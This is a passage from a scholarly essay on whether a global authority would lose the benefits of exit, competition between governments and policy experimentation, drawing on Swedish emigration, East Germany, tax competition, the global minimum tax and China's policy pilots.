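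Voice can also influence a government without threatening it. A ruler who plans to tax farmers again next year doesn't want to tax them so heavily that they eat their seed corn, but may not know how much they can pay. Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) found that rulers in agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils when the land's productivity was hard to judge from outside. In the game, by contrast, the government already knows what everybody wants, and every gain for the citizen is a loss for the government, so listening can never benefit it.

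If this is right, governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or almost impossible, and worst in between. In a town with one expensive private school, for example, the richest parents can move their children there, so they stop campaigning to improve the state school. But so few children leave that the state school doesn't suffer much from losing them. Giving a few more families the means to leave might then weaken the protest without creating enough competition to replace it.

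That would strengthen the case for a global authority. Almost everyone today would find it very hard to leave their country, so most of the world may already be in the middle range where governments are unresponsive. Removing the remaining ways to leave could push people to demand more from the government they have. The authority might also find it harder to divide them by letting the most troublesome people leave.

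However, this curve is theoretical, and nobody has plotted it for whole countries. North Koreans are about as trapped as any population on Earth, and they haven't been able to organise against their rulers. Having no way out gives people a motive to act together, but they also need to meet, talk and find out how many others agree. A regime that used the surveillance Bostrom describes to find a small group building a weapon could also use it to find one planning a demonstration. So the argument is much more convincing for a global authority with free elections and a free press than for one without them.

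Mark Warren, a political theorist, doubts that preventing people from leaving gives them much voice, even in a democracy. In an article on "exit-based empowerment" (2011), Warren argues that voice gets harder as the number of people grows, because being heard takes more education, organisation and spare time. Everyone may get to speak in a town meeting, but people without those resources tend to fall silent in a large state. A world state would be larger than any so far. Warren proposes giving ordinary people the choices that the rich already have, for example with vouchers that parents can spend at any school.

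This probably wouldn't improve the services people leave. A hospital with a long waiting list is hardly affected when one patient goes elsewhere, and most towns have only a few hospitals. But Warren's proposal shows that some kinds of exit don't require a foreign country. A world government could let people choose among schools, hospitals and perhaps local governments.

### Swedish emigration, 1867 to 1920

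The best-known study of how emigration affects politics at home is about Sweden, where a quarter of the population left in sixty years, mainly for the United States. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2018) used parish records and ships' passenger lists to trace 1.1 million emigrants back to about 2,400 municipalities. They asked whether people who stayed in the municipalities with the most emigration became politically quieter, as Hirschman's early theory suggested, or more assertive.

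A harsh local elite might cause both emigration and protest, so comparing places would not show whether one led to the other. Karadja and Prawitz therefore looked for a cause of emigration that had nothing to do with politics. Between 1864 and 1867, unusual frosts during the growing season ruined harvests, and people were more likely to respond by emigrating if they lived near Gothenburg or Malmö, the two ports that handled more than 95 per cent of emigrants. Emigrants in America then sent prepaid tickets home to relatives, so the places that lost many people early kept losing them for decades.

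Frost might have changed local politics by making people poor, and living near a port might have done so through trade. The study controls for both and relies only on the extra emigration that occurred when frost struck near a port.

By these estimates, doubling a municipality's emigration raised membership in unions and the Social Democratic Party by 2.3 percentage points, enough to move an average municipality to about the 90th percentile. A 10 per cent increase in emigration added 0.32 percentage points to participation in the general strike of 1909 and 1.2 points to the left's share of the vote between 1911 and 1921.

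Local governments also spent more on welfare where more people had emigrated. In 1919, a doubling of emigration was associated with about 1.1 kronor more in welfare spending per person, roughly 40 per cent of the average. These places were already spending more in 1918, when rich residents could still have up to 40 times as many votes as poor ones. In *Can emigration lead to political change in poor countries?*, Karadja considers this consistent with concessions by the elites who controlled the budgets.

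The town of Ljusne shows how the threat of leaving might have worked. The main employer owned every building there and banned political and union organising. In 1906, after a clash with the local Social Democratic club, it fired the club's leading members and threatened to evict others unless they stopped organising. More than a hundred workers emigrated instead. Newspapers across the country covered the story, which badly hurt the owner's reputation, and when the plant closed the next year, the company announced pensions for its older workers. The option of emigrating also made activism less risky, because an employer's blacklist did not reach America.

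Emigration also put pressure on national politicians. Members of parliament and landowners repeatedly proposed limiting it, but the government never did. In 1913 a public commission finished a 21-volume report that recommended political reforms to persuade people to stay.

Karadja and Prawitz also considered other explanations. The membership result holds even assuming that none of the emigrants would have joined a union had they stayed. Emigration did not increase membership in free churches or temperance lodges, two movements with strong American influence, so imported ideas probably don't explain the growth of the unions. But emigration seems to have sped up the shift from farming to industry, which may have helped the unions somewhat.

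The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom rejects the findings of Karadja and Prawitz's *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. In a comment, *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2020), he argues that about 30 per cent of Swedish emigrants are missing from the data and that the study doesn't fully separate emigration from the other effects of bad weather. He says that correcting any one of the problems makes the relationship disappear.

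Karadja and Prawitz (2020) replied in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"* that two tests of their own show no bias from the missing emigrants. They also argued that the comment's extra controls remove most of the useful differences between places, which makes any estimate imprecise. Their results held when they compared only places with similar frosts.

The dispute continued with a revised comment, *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), which adds that the study fails to control for people who moved within Sweden. This matters because a frost that drove some families to America may have driven others to Swedish towns. According to Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), the published version of the critique finds that the results also fail under valid cluster-robust inference,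 which accounts for similarities between observations in the same group when calculating uncertainty. This objection is serious because the frost data for the 2,400 municipalities come from only 32 weather stations. Municipalities that share a station have the same frost data, so the study has far fewer independent observations than it seems to.

The Swedish numbers are therefore too uncertain to rely on. The history of Ljusne and the 1913 commission doesn't depend on the disputed statistics, and it shows that some employers and officials worried about losing people, though not how much they changed their behaviour as a result.

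### Departures that help the ruler

In Italy, by contrast, the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher, according to a study Hirschman cites of the decade before the First World War. Many anarchists, socialists and reformers left for America, and European governments that had once banned emigration now allowed it freely.

Yet many of those governments also extended the vote during the same years. Hirschman suggested that emigration may have made this possible, because once many discontented people had left, rulers could more safely give political rights to those who stayed. If so, emigration helped democracy by making rulers feel secure, which is almost the reverse of the threat Turgot had in mind. A link between emigration and reform therefore doesn't by itself show that rulers feared losing people.

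Authoritarian governments have long got rid of opponents by letting them leave or expelling them. In 1980 the Cuban government allowed about 125,000 people to leave for the United States from the port of Mariel. The political scientist Emily Sellars argues in *Emigration and Collective Action* (2019) that the option to leave can weaken protest even among those who stay. Protests depend on many people taking part, so people who expect their neighbours to emigrate have less reason to risk joining one.

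Michael Miller and Margaret Peters find that the effect of emigration on an autocracy depends on where people go. *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (2020) uses half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries to estimate how many people would leave each autocracy, and for where, given its geography and economy. Autocracies whose emigrants were likely to go to democracies were more likely to become democratic themselves, and their rulers restricted emigration more. Where people were likely to leave mainly for economic reasons, regimes tended to last longer and to let people go more freely. Emigrants who find work abroad send money home, which can ease discontent, while those who live in a democracy may pass on political ideas. So autocrats may have less to fear from people leaving than from what those people learn abroad about other governments.

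Even governments that feel threatened by emigration don't always respond by ruling better. In the late 1950s about 15 of every 1,000 Irish people emigrated each year, mostly to Britain, and people began to talk of Ireland as a dying country. In 1958 the government adopted a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. Emigration later fell, though Hirschman leaves open whether the plan worked or Britain's weakening economy made moving there less attractive. The East German government reduced emigration by building the Berlin Wall.

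Ireland had competitive elections, in which emigration became an issue, and had no realistic way to stop people from leaving. Both facts probably mattered. Exit alarmed both governments, but only Irish voters could punish a government that failed to respond.

### East Germany in 1989

For almost three decades after the Berlin Wall went up, East Germans were mostly quiet, and outside observers thought the regime was stable. In May 1989, Hungary began to open its border with Austria. East Germans could travel to Hungary, so they now had a way around the Wall. Thousands left during the summer and autumn, and huge crowds protested in Leipzig and East Berlin. In November, the government opened the Wall.

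Clark, Golder and Golder see this as striking confirmation of their game. The regime had always needed its people, but it could ignore them as long as they had nowhere to go. Once E rose above 0, people complained and the government gave way. On this reading, the earlier silence showed only that East Germans were powerless.

Events in East Germany also made Hirschman revise his theory. He had expected exit and voice to work against each other, but in an essay on the fate of the German Democratic Republic (1993), he wrote that they had reinforced each other in 1989. People who saw friends and colleagues leave realised how widespread the discontent was. Some demonstrators in Leipzig chanted that they wanted to get out, others answered that they were staying, and the second chant worried the authorities more.

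Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration and protest across East German counties in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003) and found an inverted U. Where few people had left, more departures went with more protest, apparently because each one signalled that others were unhappy too. Beyond a certain point, further departures went with less protest, because they broke up the groups of friends and colleagues through which people organised. This fits Hirschman's thinking that exit can either strengthen or weaken protest, and suggests that how many people leave matters as much as whether they can.

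It is hard to say how much exit contributed to the outcome. The Soviet Union had sent troops to crush protests in East Germany in 1953, but it did not do so in 1989. Had it intervened again, the same emigration and protests might have ended differently. East Germans could also leave only because Hungary decided to stop guarding its border on East Germany's behalf and West Germany accepted everyone who came. They needed the help of three other governments, none of which would be independent under a single global authority.

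### How far premise 1 holds

The ability to leave can restrain a ruler only if the ruler needs the people who might go and can't easily stop or replace them. Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a general claim about rulers. It fits capital and scarce skills best, and poor and persecuted people worst, because a government may not mind losing them. For them, the main value of exit is reaching safety.

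Some of this restraint might also remain within a larger state. Robert Margo's 1991 study of the American South, cited by Karadja and Prawitz, concluded that black people's ability to move away limited how far local officials could discriminate against black schools. Black families could move without leaving the United States. If a world government allowed free internal movement, as Somin thinks it might, local rulers could face similar pressure. But as in Sharp's enlarged Canada, no one could escape the authority itself by moving.

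## When competition between governments helps and when it harms

Premise 2 is that competition between governments improves them. The best-known model of such competition is about suburbs and was proposed in 1956 by the American economist Charles Tiebout. A council finds it hard to learn how much residents want a park or a school, because residents who expect to pay according to what they say they want have reason to understate it. Tiebout argued that residents show what they want by choosing where to live.

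Suppose that half the families in an area have children and are willing to pay for good schools, while the other half are elderly and would rather keep the money. If they all live in one town, any level of school spending leaves some of them dissatisfied. If there are two towns, the families with children can move to one and vote for good schools, and the elderly can move to the other and vote for low taxes.

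This result assumes that people can move at no cost, know every town's taxes and services, have many towns to choose from and don't have to worry about finding work. It also assumes that no town's policies help or harm people in neighboring towns. The suburbs of a big city come closest to meeting these conditions. A 1982 study of Michigan households by Edward Gramlich and Daniel Rubinfeld found that people in the same town agreed more about public spending in large metropolitan areas, where they had more towns to choose from. Countries are much further from meeting the conditions, since few people can move freely between them and one country's pollution or weapons can harm another's people.

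Tiebout also assumes that councils don't want to exploit anyone. His model explains how variety among councils can give more people what they want, but it doesn't show that competition restrains a bad ruler.

### Competition as a limit on taxation

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan were much more pessimistic about government in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They assumed that a government raises as much revenue as it can, whatever its citizens want, and that elections do little to stop it. Suppose a province charges each household 30 for services that cost 20. If households can easily move, a neighbouring province can attract them by charging 27, and another by charging 24. Every province would still like to overcharge, but competition pushes the tax towards 20. Brennan and Buchanan thought this could replace much of the need for a constitutional limit on taxes. They also expected governments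 to try to escape this competition by colluding, for example by having a central government collect the taxes and share them out.

*Federalism and Individual Sovereignty* (Buchanan 1996) argues that a few residents who might leave can protect everyone else, including people who would never consider moving. This protection works only if the government has to treat everyone alike. If it can give a mobile company a private tax break, shopkeepers who can't move gain nothing from the company's threat to leave, and they may have to make up the lost revenue.

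Buchanan wants governments to compete under a higher authority, because without one, provinces could block trade and stop people from leaving. His ideal is a central government strong enough to keep trade and movement open across the whole territory, under a constitution that bars it from doing much else. He wanted Europe to create such a government, and he complained that British opponents of the idea seemed not to mind coercion as long as it came from their own parliament.

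In 1995 the political scientist Barry Weingast arrived at a similar design from a different problem: a state strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. Under what he calls market-preserving federalism, lower governments have the main responsibility for regulating their economies, and the central government stops them from putting up barriers to one another's goods. The lower governments must also live within their means, since a province that expects a bailout has less to lose by driving business away. The centre must not be able to change the division of powers at will. One of Weingast's examples is the United States in the nineteenth century, when a state that burdened business heavily risked losing it to other states.

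So premise 2 can also count in favor of global authority, because a world government that opened every border and did little else could make countries compete much harder than they do now. But Somin's doubt that constitutional limits last would apply to that government's limits too.

### Comparing governments without moving

Voters can also put governments in competition by comparing them. Suppose two neighbouring American states each need an extra $10 per person because medical costs have risen. An honest governor raises taxes by $10, while one who wants another $20 to waste raises them by $30 and blames medical costs. Voters who see only their own tax bills can't tell whether the excuse is true, but they can if they know that the state next door faced the same costs and raised taxes by only $10.

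The economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case turned this idea into a model of yardstick competition and tested it on American governors. In the simplest version, the costs of neighbouring states always rise and fall together, so a bad governor who takes as much as possible can escape detection only if the neighbouring governor is bad too. If half of all candidates are bad, comparing the two states halves the chance that voters re-elect a bad governor by mistake.

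In *Incumbent Behavior*, Besley and Case (1992) compared the two-year change in each state's taxes with the average change in neighbouring states. They then looked at whether the governor lost the next election or retired without seeking another office. Their longer dataset covered 266 elections from 1962 to 1989. Governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose, but this effect disappeared if neighbouring states raised theirs by a similar amount.

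Governors also appeared to watch their neighbours. When taxes in the surrounding states rose by a dollar, a state's own taxes rose by roughly 10 to 15 cents. A regional recession might have pushed all the taxes up together, so Besley and Case also estimated the link using only the part of the neighbours' tax changes predictable from those states' own economies and populations. The link remained, though its size varied a lot with the method.

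Migration between states would not produce the election results. If people who disliked a tax rise left, the remaining voters would be more content, and the governor's chances would improve. Besley and Case therefore seem to have found something other than Tiebout's sorting, and they kept this interpretation in the published article (1995). But Vermeir (2006), in *Tax policy and yardstick voting*, notes that Federico Revelli found no evidence of yardstick voting in British local elections between 1979 and 1990.

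Yardstick competition might partly survive under a world government, because voters could still compare one province with another. But they could not compare the world government with anything, since no other government would face the same costs at the same time. Comparison also fails to expose misrule that governments share, so if both governors in the example waste $20, neither looks worse than the other.

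### The race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, one government lowers its taxes or loosens its rules to attract business, others follow, and all of them end up with lower taxes or looser rules than they wanted. Critics of competition between governments think this happens often and mostly harms people who can't move.

Benvenisti (1999), in *Exit and Voice in the Age of Globalization*, points out that producers and employers can escape strict rules by moving operations abroad, while consumers and employees have no similar option. He argues that producers in different countries often want the same things, and because they are few and well organised, they can get their governments to agree to rules that suit them at the expense of their own workers and customers. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to see this mainly as rivalry between nations. If he is right, exit can give some citizens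 more power over others without improving government.

A German tax shows how much power capital can have over a government. In autumn 1987 West Germany announced that it would take 10 per cent of interest income at source. According to Sinn's *The New Systems Competition* (2004), 3 billion marks of long-term capital had flowed into the country in the year before the announcement, and 95 billion flowed out in the year after it. The government repealed the tax four months after introducing it.

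Hans-Werner Sinn, a German economist, argues that governments have responded to such pressure by taxing wages instead. In the rich countries of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), wage taxes rose from 45 per cent to nearly 60 per cent of tax revenue over about fifty years. These figures include social insurance contributions, so some of the increase probably comes from larger pension and health schemes.

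He also doubts that mobile companies will pay for the public facilities they use. Suppose a port costs 100 a year to run, and each of the ten companies that use it adds 5 in wear and crowding. Countries that compete for the companies will lower the charge per company towards 5, which brings in a total of 50. People who can't leave, including many low-paid workers, have to pay the other 50. Sinn calls this "a race below the bottom", because the poor are subsidising the owners of capital.

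Sinn's general explanation is that states took on the tasks that private markets handle badly. Competition between states brings a market back for those tasks, so the old failure is likely to return. Sinn calls this the selection principle and modelled it in *The Selection Principle and Market Failure in Systems Competition* (1997). He thinks it makes comparisons between competing firms and competing states misleading.

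The welfare state is one of his examples. Nobody can buy private insurance against being born with poor prospects, because by the time people are old enough to sign a contract, the lucky ones know they don't need it. States provide this insurance through taxes and benefits. But if people can move, each country gains by treating the rich slightly better and the poor slightly worse than its neighbours do. When every country does this, nobody has a reason to move, and every country ends up with less insurance.

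Competition between governments can also weaken bank regulation. Customers can't easily judge whether a bank is taking foolish risks, so they rely on a regulator. But if many of the bank's creditors are foreign, its home country can gain from lax rules, because the bank keeps the extra profit when its gambles succeed and foreigners bear much of the loss when it fails.

Sinn predicted that European countries would dismantle their welfare states. They have not done so, though he expected the process to take decades. But the average company tax rate in OECD countries fell from above 47 per cent in the early 1980s to about 23 per cent in 2021, according to *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026). Anyone who shares Brennan and Buchanan's view of government would count this fall as a success.

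Sinn accepts that competition forces badly run states to copy better-run neighbours and so serve their own interests more efficiently. But he objects that a country can often serve its own interests by harming others.

### A safety rule in two countries

In a simple game, two identical countries each have a safety rule for a dangerous industry. A country that loosens its rule gains 3 in jobs and investment but causes expected harm of 4. If all the harm falls at home, loosening leaves the country worse off by 1, so neither loosens its rule.

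Now suppose that half the harm falls on the other country. A country that loosens its rule still gains 3 but suffers only 2 of the harm it causes, so it is better off by 1 whatever the other country does. Both countries therefore loosen their rules. Each gains 3 but suffers 2 from its own industry and 2 from its neighbour's, which leaves it worse off by 1 than if both had kept their rules.

| Where the harm falls | What a country does | Its result if the other keeps the rule | Its result if the other loosens |
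|---|---|---|---|
| All at home | Keeps the rule | 0 | 0 |
| All at home | Loosens it | −1 | −1 |
| Half at home, half abroad | Keeps the rule | 0 | −2 |
| Half at home, half abroad | Loosens it | 1 | −1 |

More generally, let g be the gain from loosening, h the total harm, and s the share of the harm that falls at home. A country acting alone will loosen if g is greater than sh, but the world loses if g is less than h. Competition therefore gives the wrong result whenever g lies between sh and h. With a gain of 3 and a harm of 4, this happens if less than three-quarters of the harm falls at home.

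Harm at home restrains a government only if the government cares about the victims. If it ignores harm to poor villagers, it will act as though that harm fell abroad. A government can also impose costs on other countries without putting anyone in physical danger. If it attracts a company by cutting its tax rate, the country the company leaves loses revenue.

With catastrophic technologies, most of the harm can fall abroad even if the country that causes it also suffers terribly. Suppose that each of 200 countries can gain 3 by relaxing the rules for laboratories that study dangerous germs. Each country that does so creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic in which every country would lose 1,000. Relaxing the rules looks worthwhile to each country because its own expected loss from doing so is only 1. If all 200 do it, the chance of a pandemic is about 18 per cent, and each country gains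 3 but faces an expected loss of about 181. This can happen even if no government is corrupt or indifferent to its own people.

The two countries in the original game could also solve their problem without a world authority, by agreeing that each will keep its rule as long as the other does. A country that broke the agreement would gain 1 now and lose 1 in every later year, which isn't worth it if the country values next year's results at least half as much as this year's. This supports Somin's view that a few major powers can often cooperate without a world state. The argument is less reassuring with 200 countries, since each may hope that nobody will notice if it breaks the agreement. The agreement also gives no protection if the first breach causes the catastrophe.

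### The global minimum tax

Governments have already tried to limit tax competition without creating a world state. In October 2021, more than 135 countries and other jurisdictions agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinational companies with yearly revenue above €750 million. The participating governments, rather than a central body, collect the tax under rules that also cover profits in countries that haven't joined.

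Suppose a French company has a subsidiary on an island that taxes its profit of 100 at 5 per cent, which is 10 less than the 15 per cent minimum requires. The island can collect the missing 10 with a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, France can collect the money from the parent company. If France hasn't adopted the rule that lets it do so, other participating countries where the company operates could collect the money, dividing it according to how much of the business each one hosts. The island therefore can't shield the company by staying out, and it gives up the revenue if it does. The full calculation exempts some of the profit from real local activity, such as a factory with staff.

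This gives countries a reason to join even if they dislike the agreement. Koch and colleagues found that a country was more likely to adopt a domestic top-up tax if more of its main foreign investors came from countries that tax parent companies in this way. Fourteen of the 22 jurisdictions they classify as tax havens had adopted a domestic top-up tax by 2026.

Yet most of the world has not put the agreement into law. Koch and colleagues had information on 218 jurisdictions. By 2026, 33 of them had adopted all three rules, 30 had adopted one or two, and 155 had adopted none. Most of the full adopters are in Europe. China, India and the United States had taken no substantial steps.

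The United States has also won special treatment for its companies. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that the G7 countries agreed in June 2025 to exempt groups with American parent companies from the two rules that let other countries tax profits earned elsewhere, on the grounds that US law already taxed those profits enough. The countries negotiating through the OECD adopted the exemption in January 2026. A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* notes that American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes and that no other country had yet qualified for the exemption.

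The Cayman Islands, for example, have no domestic top-up tax. France can collect the missing tax on a French company's profits there, but neither France nor any other country can use the two rules to collect it from an American company, which has to deal only with US tax law. A French company can't escape by buying an American subsidiary. *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains that the treatment depends on where the ultimate parent is.

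Early evidence suggests that the minimum tax has raised what companies pay without driving much business away. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* (OECD, 2026) compares companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it. It finds that effective tax rates rose in 2024 for companies covered by the tax, relative to those that weren't, with no statistically significant fall in investment or jobs. One year is a short time to close a factory or choose another site, so a larger effect may still appear.

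The long decline in tax rates has also stopped. By 2025 the average rate in OECD countries had risen to about 24 per cent, and in tax havens it had risen from 13.3 per cent in 2021 to 14.6 per cent. Koch and colleagues caution that governments also needed money after the COVID-19 pandemic, so the agreement may not fully explain the change.

Countries have found other ways to compete, such as tax credits. Suppose a company earns 100, owes 15 in tax and receives a tax credit of 10. If the credit counted as a tax cut, the company's rate would be 5 per cent and the top-up tax would take back all 10. But the rules count certain credits, including those the government will pay out in cash, as extra income. The company's rate is then 15 out of 110, or 13.6 per cent, so the top-up tax takes only 1.5 and the company keeps 8.5 of the credit.

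Ireland and Singapore are among the countries that have introduced or redesigned credits to qualify for this treatment. Bermuda introduced a 15 per cent tax on large multinationals in 2025 and then created credits to remain attractive to them. Sinn had similarly warned in 2004 that countries with a common company tax would compete by giving companies too much infrastructure.

By late 2026, several tax havens were benefiting from the agreement. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) collects press reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large revenue gains. Guernsey's treasury lead told the *Financial Times* that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. Speck also quotes the tax scholar Andrew Leahey, who thinks the better test of success is whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits.

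On Brennan and Buchanan's assumptions, the minimum tax is a cartel, because governments that would otherwise compete have agreed on a minimum price and can take away the business advantage of any government that undercuts it. On Sinn's assumptions, it partly corrects a failure of competition, because it lets governments tax mobile capital without fearing that others will undercut them. The disagreement is mainly about what governments do with the money. Sinn's view could fit a country that spends the extra revenue on hospitals, and Brennan and Buchanan's could fit one where it goes to the president's relatives.

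A minimum tax of 15 per cent on company profits seems more like a cure for harmful competition than a cartel of governments. A company that records its profits on an island where it employs almost nobody has not found a better government, and the agreement still lets countries compete for real factories and staff. Most OECD countries also tax companies well above the minimum. If governments used the same rules to enforce a minimum of 40 per cent, it would be harder to defend them against the charge of running a cartel.

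The minimum tax is much less promising as a model for controlling catastrophic technologies. A tax that reaches most large companies still raises most of the money, even if the most powerful country wins an exemption and some islands stay out. But a ban on an engineered germ could fail completely because of one exempt country or one laboratory on an island that stayed out.

### The policies that competition improves

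Competition improves a government most reliably when the people harmed by its policies live under it and can punish it by leaving or voting, as with a wasteful tax office or a slow court. Premise 2 is sound for much of the ordinary business of government, although competition often benefits mobile companies more than workers. The premise is false for policies that mainly harm foreigners, and dangerous technologies are the most serious case. If an authority stopped countries from relaxing safety rules for these technologies in order to compete, it would remove very little that protects people from misrule.

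This doesn't show that the authority would do the job well. Sinn himself warns that failures of competition are not enough to justify central control, because the central authority may do even worse. The limits of the authority's job would also be hard to define. Almost every policy affects foreigners to some extent, and many governments already regard a neighbour's low tax rate as harmful to them. An authority with the power to correct any cross-border harm could justify regulating nearly everything, including the policies that competition now improves.

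## Learning from many governments at once

Premise 3 is that variety among governments helps people find out which policies are better. People learn this when governments try different policies, somebody compares the results, and other governments copy the policies that worked. In 1883, for example, Germany made health insurance compulsory for many industrial workers. Germany had not waited for another country to go first, so in 1908 David Lloyd George, then Britain's chancellor, could go to study German social insurance. Parliament passed a British scheme in 1911.

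### How much variety is worth

Suppose the quality of possible policies follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with most policies near the average. The standard deviation measures how spread out they are, and about one policy in six is more than one standard deviation better than average. A government that picks a policy without knowing how good it is can expect an average one. If ten governments pick independently, the best of their policies will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and with 50 governments it will be about 2.2 above.

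If new ways of teaching reading raise test scores by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, the best of ten would raise them by about 16 points and the best of 50 by about 19. Going from one trial to ten therefore adds about 6 points, and going from ten to 50 adds only about 3 more.

Governments seldom choose policies independently, though. Their officials read the same research and hire the same consultants, so their policies tend to have the same strengths and faults. If the results of any two policies have a correlation of ρ, the best policy's expected lead over the average is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the results were independent, so a correlation of 0.75 halves the lead.

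| Number of trials | Lead of the best policy if trials are independent | Lead if trials are correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.37 |

With this much correlation, 50 trials provide less information than five independent ones, and 200, roughly the number of countries in the world, provide about as much as seven. The number of governments therefore matters much less than how independently they choose. Comparison also can't reveal a mistake that every government has made. If all 50 school systems rely on the same wrong theory of how children learn to read, ranking them will show which one applied the theory best.

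The second step loses some of the gain too, because the country with the best results may have been lucky. If luck causes as much of the variation in results as the policies do, the policy that looks best among ten will on average be only 1.1 standard deviations better than the average policy. The third step can lose nearly all of it, because if nobody copies the best policy, only one country benefits and the average country is no better off than with a single trial.

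More trials also produce worse failures. The worst of 200 independent policies is as far below the average as the best is above it. That may be tolerable when a bad policy harms only the people who live under it, but varying the safety rules for germ laboratories can do great harm before anyone learns from it.

### Why separate governments try too little

The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state within a federation could serve as a laboratory for the rest of the country. Unlike a laboratory, which is usually paid for its discoveries, a state that tries a new policy bears the losses if it fails, and other states can copy it freely if it succeeds. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) showed how this free-riding discourages politicians who want reelection from trying new policies.

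Suppose ten countries can each try a new policy at a cost of 1, with an even chance of success. A success is worth 3 to every country, since the others can copy it freely. A country on its own would run the trial, because an even chance of 3 is worth 1.5. But once one country has committed to a trial, a second helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds. That one-in-four chance is worth 0.75 to the country running the second trial, less than its cost, so the other nine wait. Together, the ten would do best with four trials, which would raise the chance of at least one success from 50 to 94 per cent.

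A central government can avoid this problem because it has reason to count the benefits to every region. It also doesn't have to impose the same policy everywhere. Cai and Treisman (2007) point out in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that even very centralised states run local trials. In the 1970s the Soviet government let the republic of Georgia try Hungarian-style farm management, which later became the model for new farming bodies across the Soviet Union. A 2003 survey counted well over 100 pilot schemes in Britain in the previous five years and warned that the government might run out of places not already in one.

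In Cai and Treisman's model of elections, a central government usually runs at least as many policy trials as separate local governments would, and with a large number of regions it always runs more. Separate governments run too few trials for the common good, and a central government usually runs too many. One reason a central government runs more is that a candidate who needs to win only two regions out of three can promise a risky trial in the third and use the results to benefit the other two. Under a world authority, provinces that had voted for the losing side could become test sites for the rest.

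Separate governments in the model also duplicate one another's work, since each tries the policy that looks most promising. A central government can reduce this duplication by giving each region a different policy to try. But the model assumes central and local governments are equally competent and leaves out any advantage local officials have from knowing local conditions.

Besides running too few trials, separate governments may choose trials that are hard for others to learn from. Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, model two districts that want different versions of a policy, such as a health reform that relies more or less on the market. If both tried versions near the middle, either could easily use the other's success. But each wants the other to run its own trial. When their preferences differ moderately, each therefore tries a version that its neighbour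 would dislike copying, even if this version is more extreme than its own people want. Both would be better off if they could agree to try the versions they preferred.

Callander and Harstad also consider a central government that waits for the trial results and then imposes one district's policy on both. Each district wants its own policy to be chosen, so it may have more reason to run a trial and to try a version the other could accept. This can work when the districts are similar and trials are unlikely to succeed. It works badly with many districts, because another district will probably succeed, and a district that runs a successful trial may still have to give up its policy. With ten districts, leaving them alone is always better if each trial has at least a one-in-ten chance of success, and with 200 the threshold would be one in 200.

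Having many governments favours central control in Cai and Treisman's model because the central government orders the trials. It favours separate governments in Callander and Harstad's model because the central government only picks a winning policy afterwards. A world authority that wanted to learn would have to organise trials itself, since merely standardising whatever its members had found would discourage them from looking for better policies.

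Callander and Harstad find that separate districts can also reach the best possible outcome without a central policy if a district that copies a success pays the district that discovered it. Countries could in principle agree to such payments by treaty.

Governments learn from one another even without payments. Callander and Harstad cite a 2011 study by Buera, Monge-Naranjo and Primiceri that attributes most of the late twentieth century's move towards market policies to countries learning from similar countries. Similarity matters because a policy that works in Denmark may fail in Chad. Governments therefore learn most when similar places try different policies.

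### Policy trials in China

No government has organised policy trials on a larger scale than China's. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 official documents to identify 633 trials that central ministries launched between 1980 and 2020. Typically, a ministry chose several provinces, the provinces chose cities or counties, and the central government extended the policy nationwide if it was satisfied with the results. About 46 per cent of the policies never became national. The government often didn't extend a policy even when it had published a timetable for doing so before the trial began, so the trials were more than a formality.

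But officials often held these trials in unrepresentative places. In 2011, for instance, the government tested carbon trading in five cities and two provinces, all among the country's most developed areas. In more than 80 per cent of the trials, the test sites were richer on average than the places that didn't take part. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to officials' own interests. Local politicians who hoped for promotion were keener to take part, and ministers favoured places where they had political connections.

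Local governments also spent almost 5 per cent more on the relevant policy area during a trial, especially where the politicians in charge had good prospects of promotion. This extra spending disappeared when the policy went national, and the central government did not fully allow for it when deciding which policies to adopt. The central government was also more likely to adopt a policy nationally if a test site happened to receive a windfall from land sales during the trial, although the windfall had nothing to do with how well the policy worked. Once a policy was national, places that resembled the test sites benefited more than the rest of the country.

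Independent countries can also mislead one another, since a policy may look good only because the country that tried it is rich. But Swedish ministers gain little if Brazil copies their policy, so they have less reason to manipulate a trial to impress Brazil, whereas Chinese politicians were trying to impress the government that controlled their careers. Wang and Yang also cite a study by DellaVigna and Kim that found little tendency for the American states that lead in policy innovation to be the richer ones.

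Governments also learn from policies that begin outside formal trials. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80 per cent of new ideas had started in local government. Roughly two-thirds of these local ideas spread to several other prefectures within three years, and almost a quarter eventually became national pilots or directives. Innovation depended much more on who ran a place than on the place itself. When a politician left office in the place where they had created a policy, its rate of adoption elsewhere fell by about 40 per cent. Cities were also less likely to copy each other when their leaders were close competitors for promotion.

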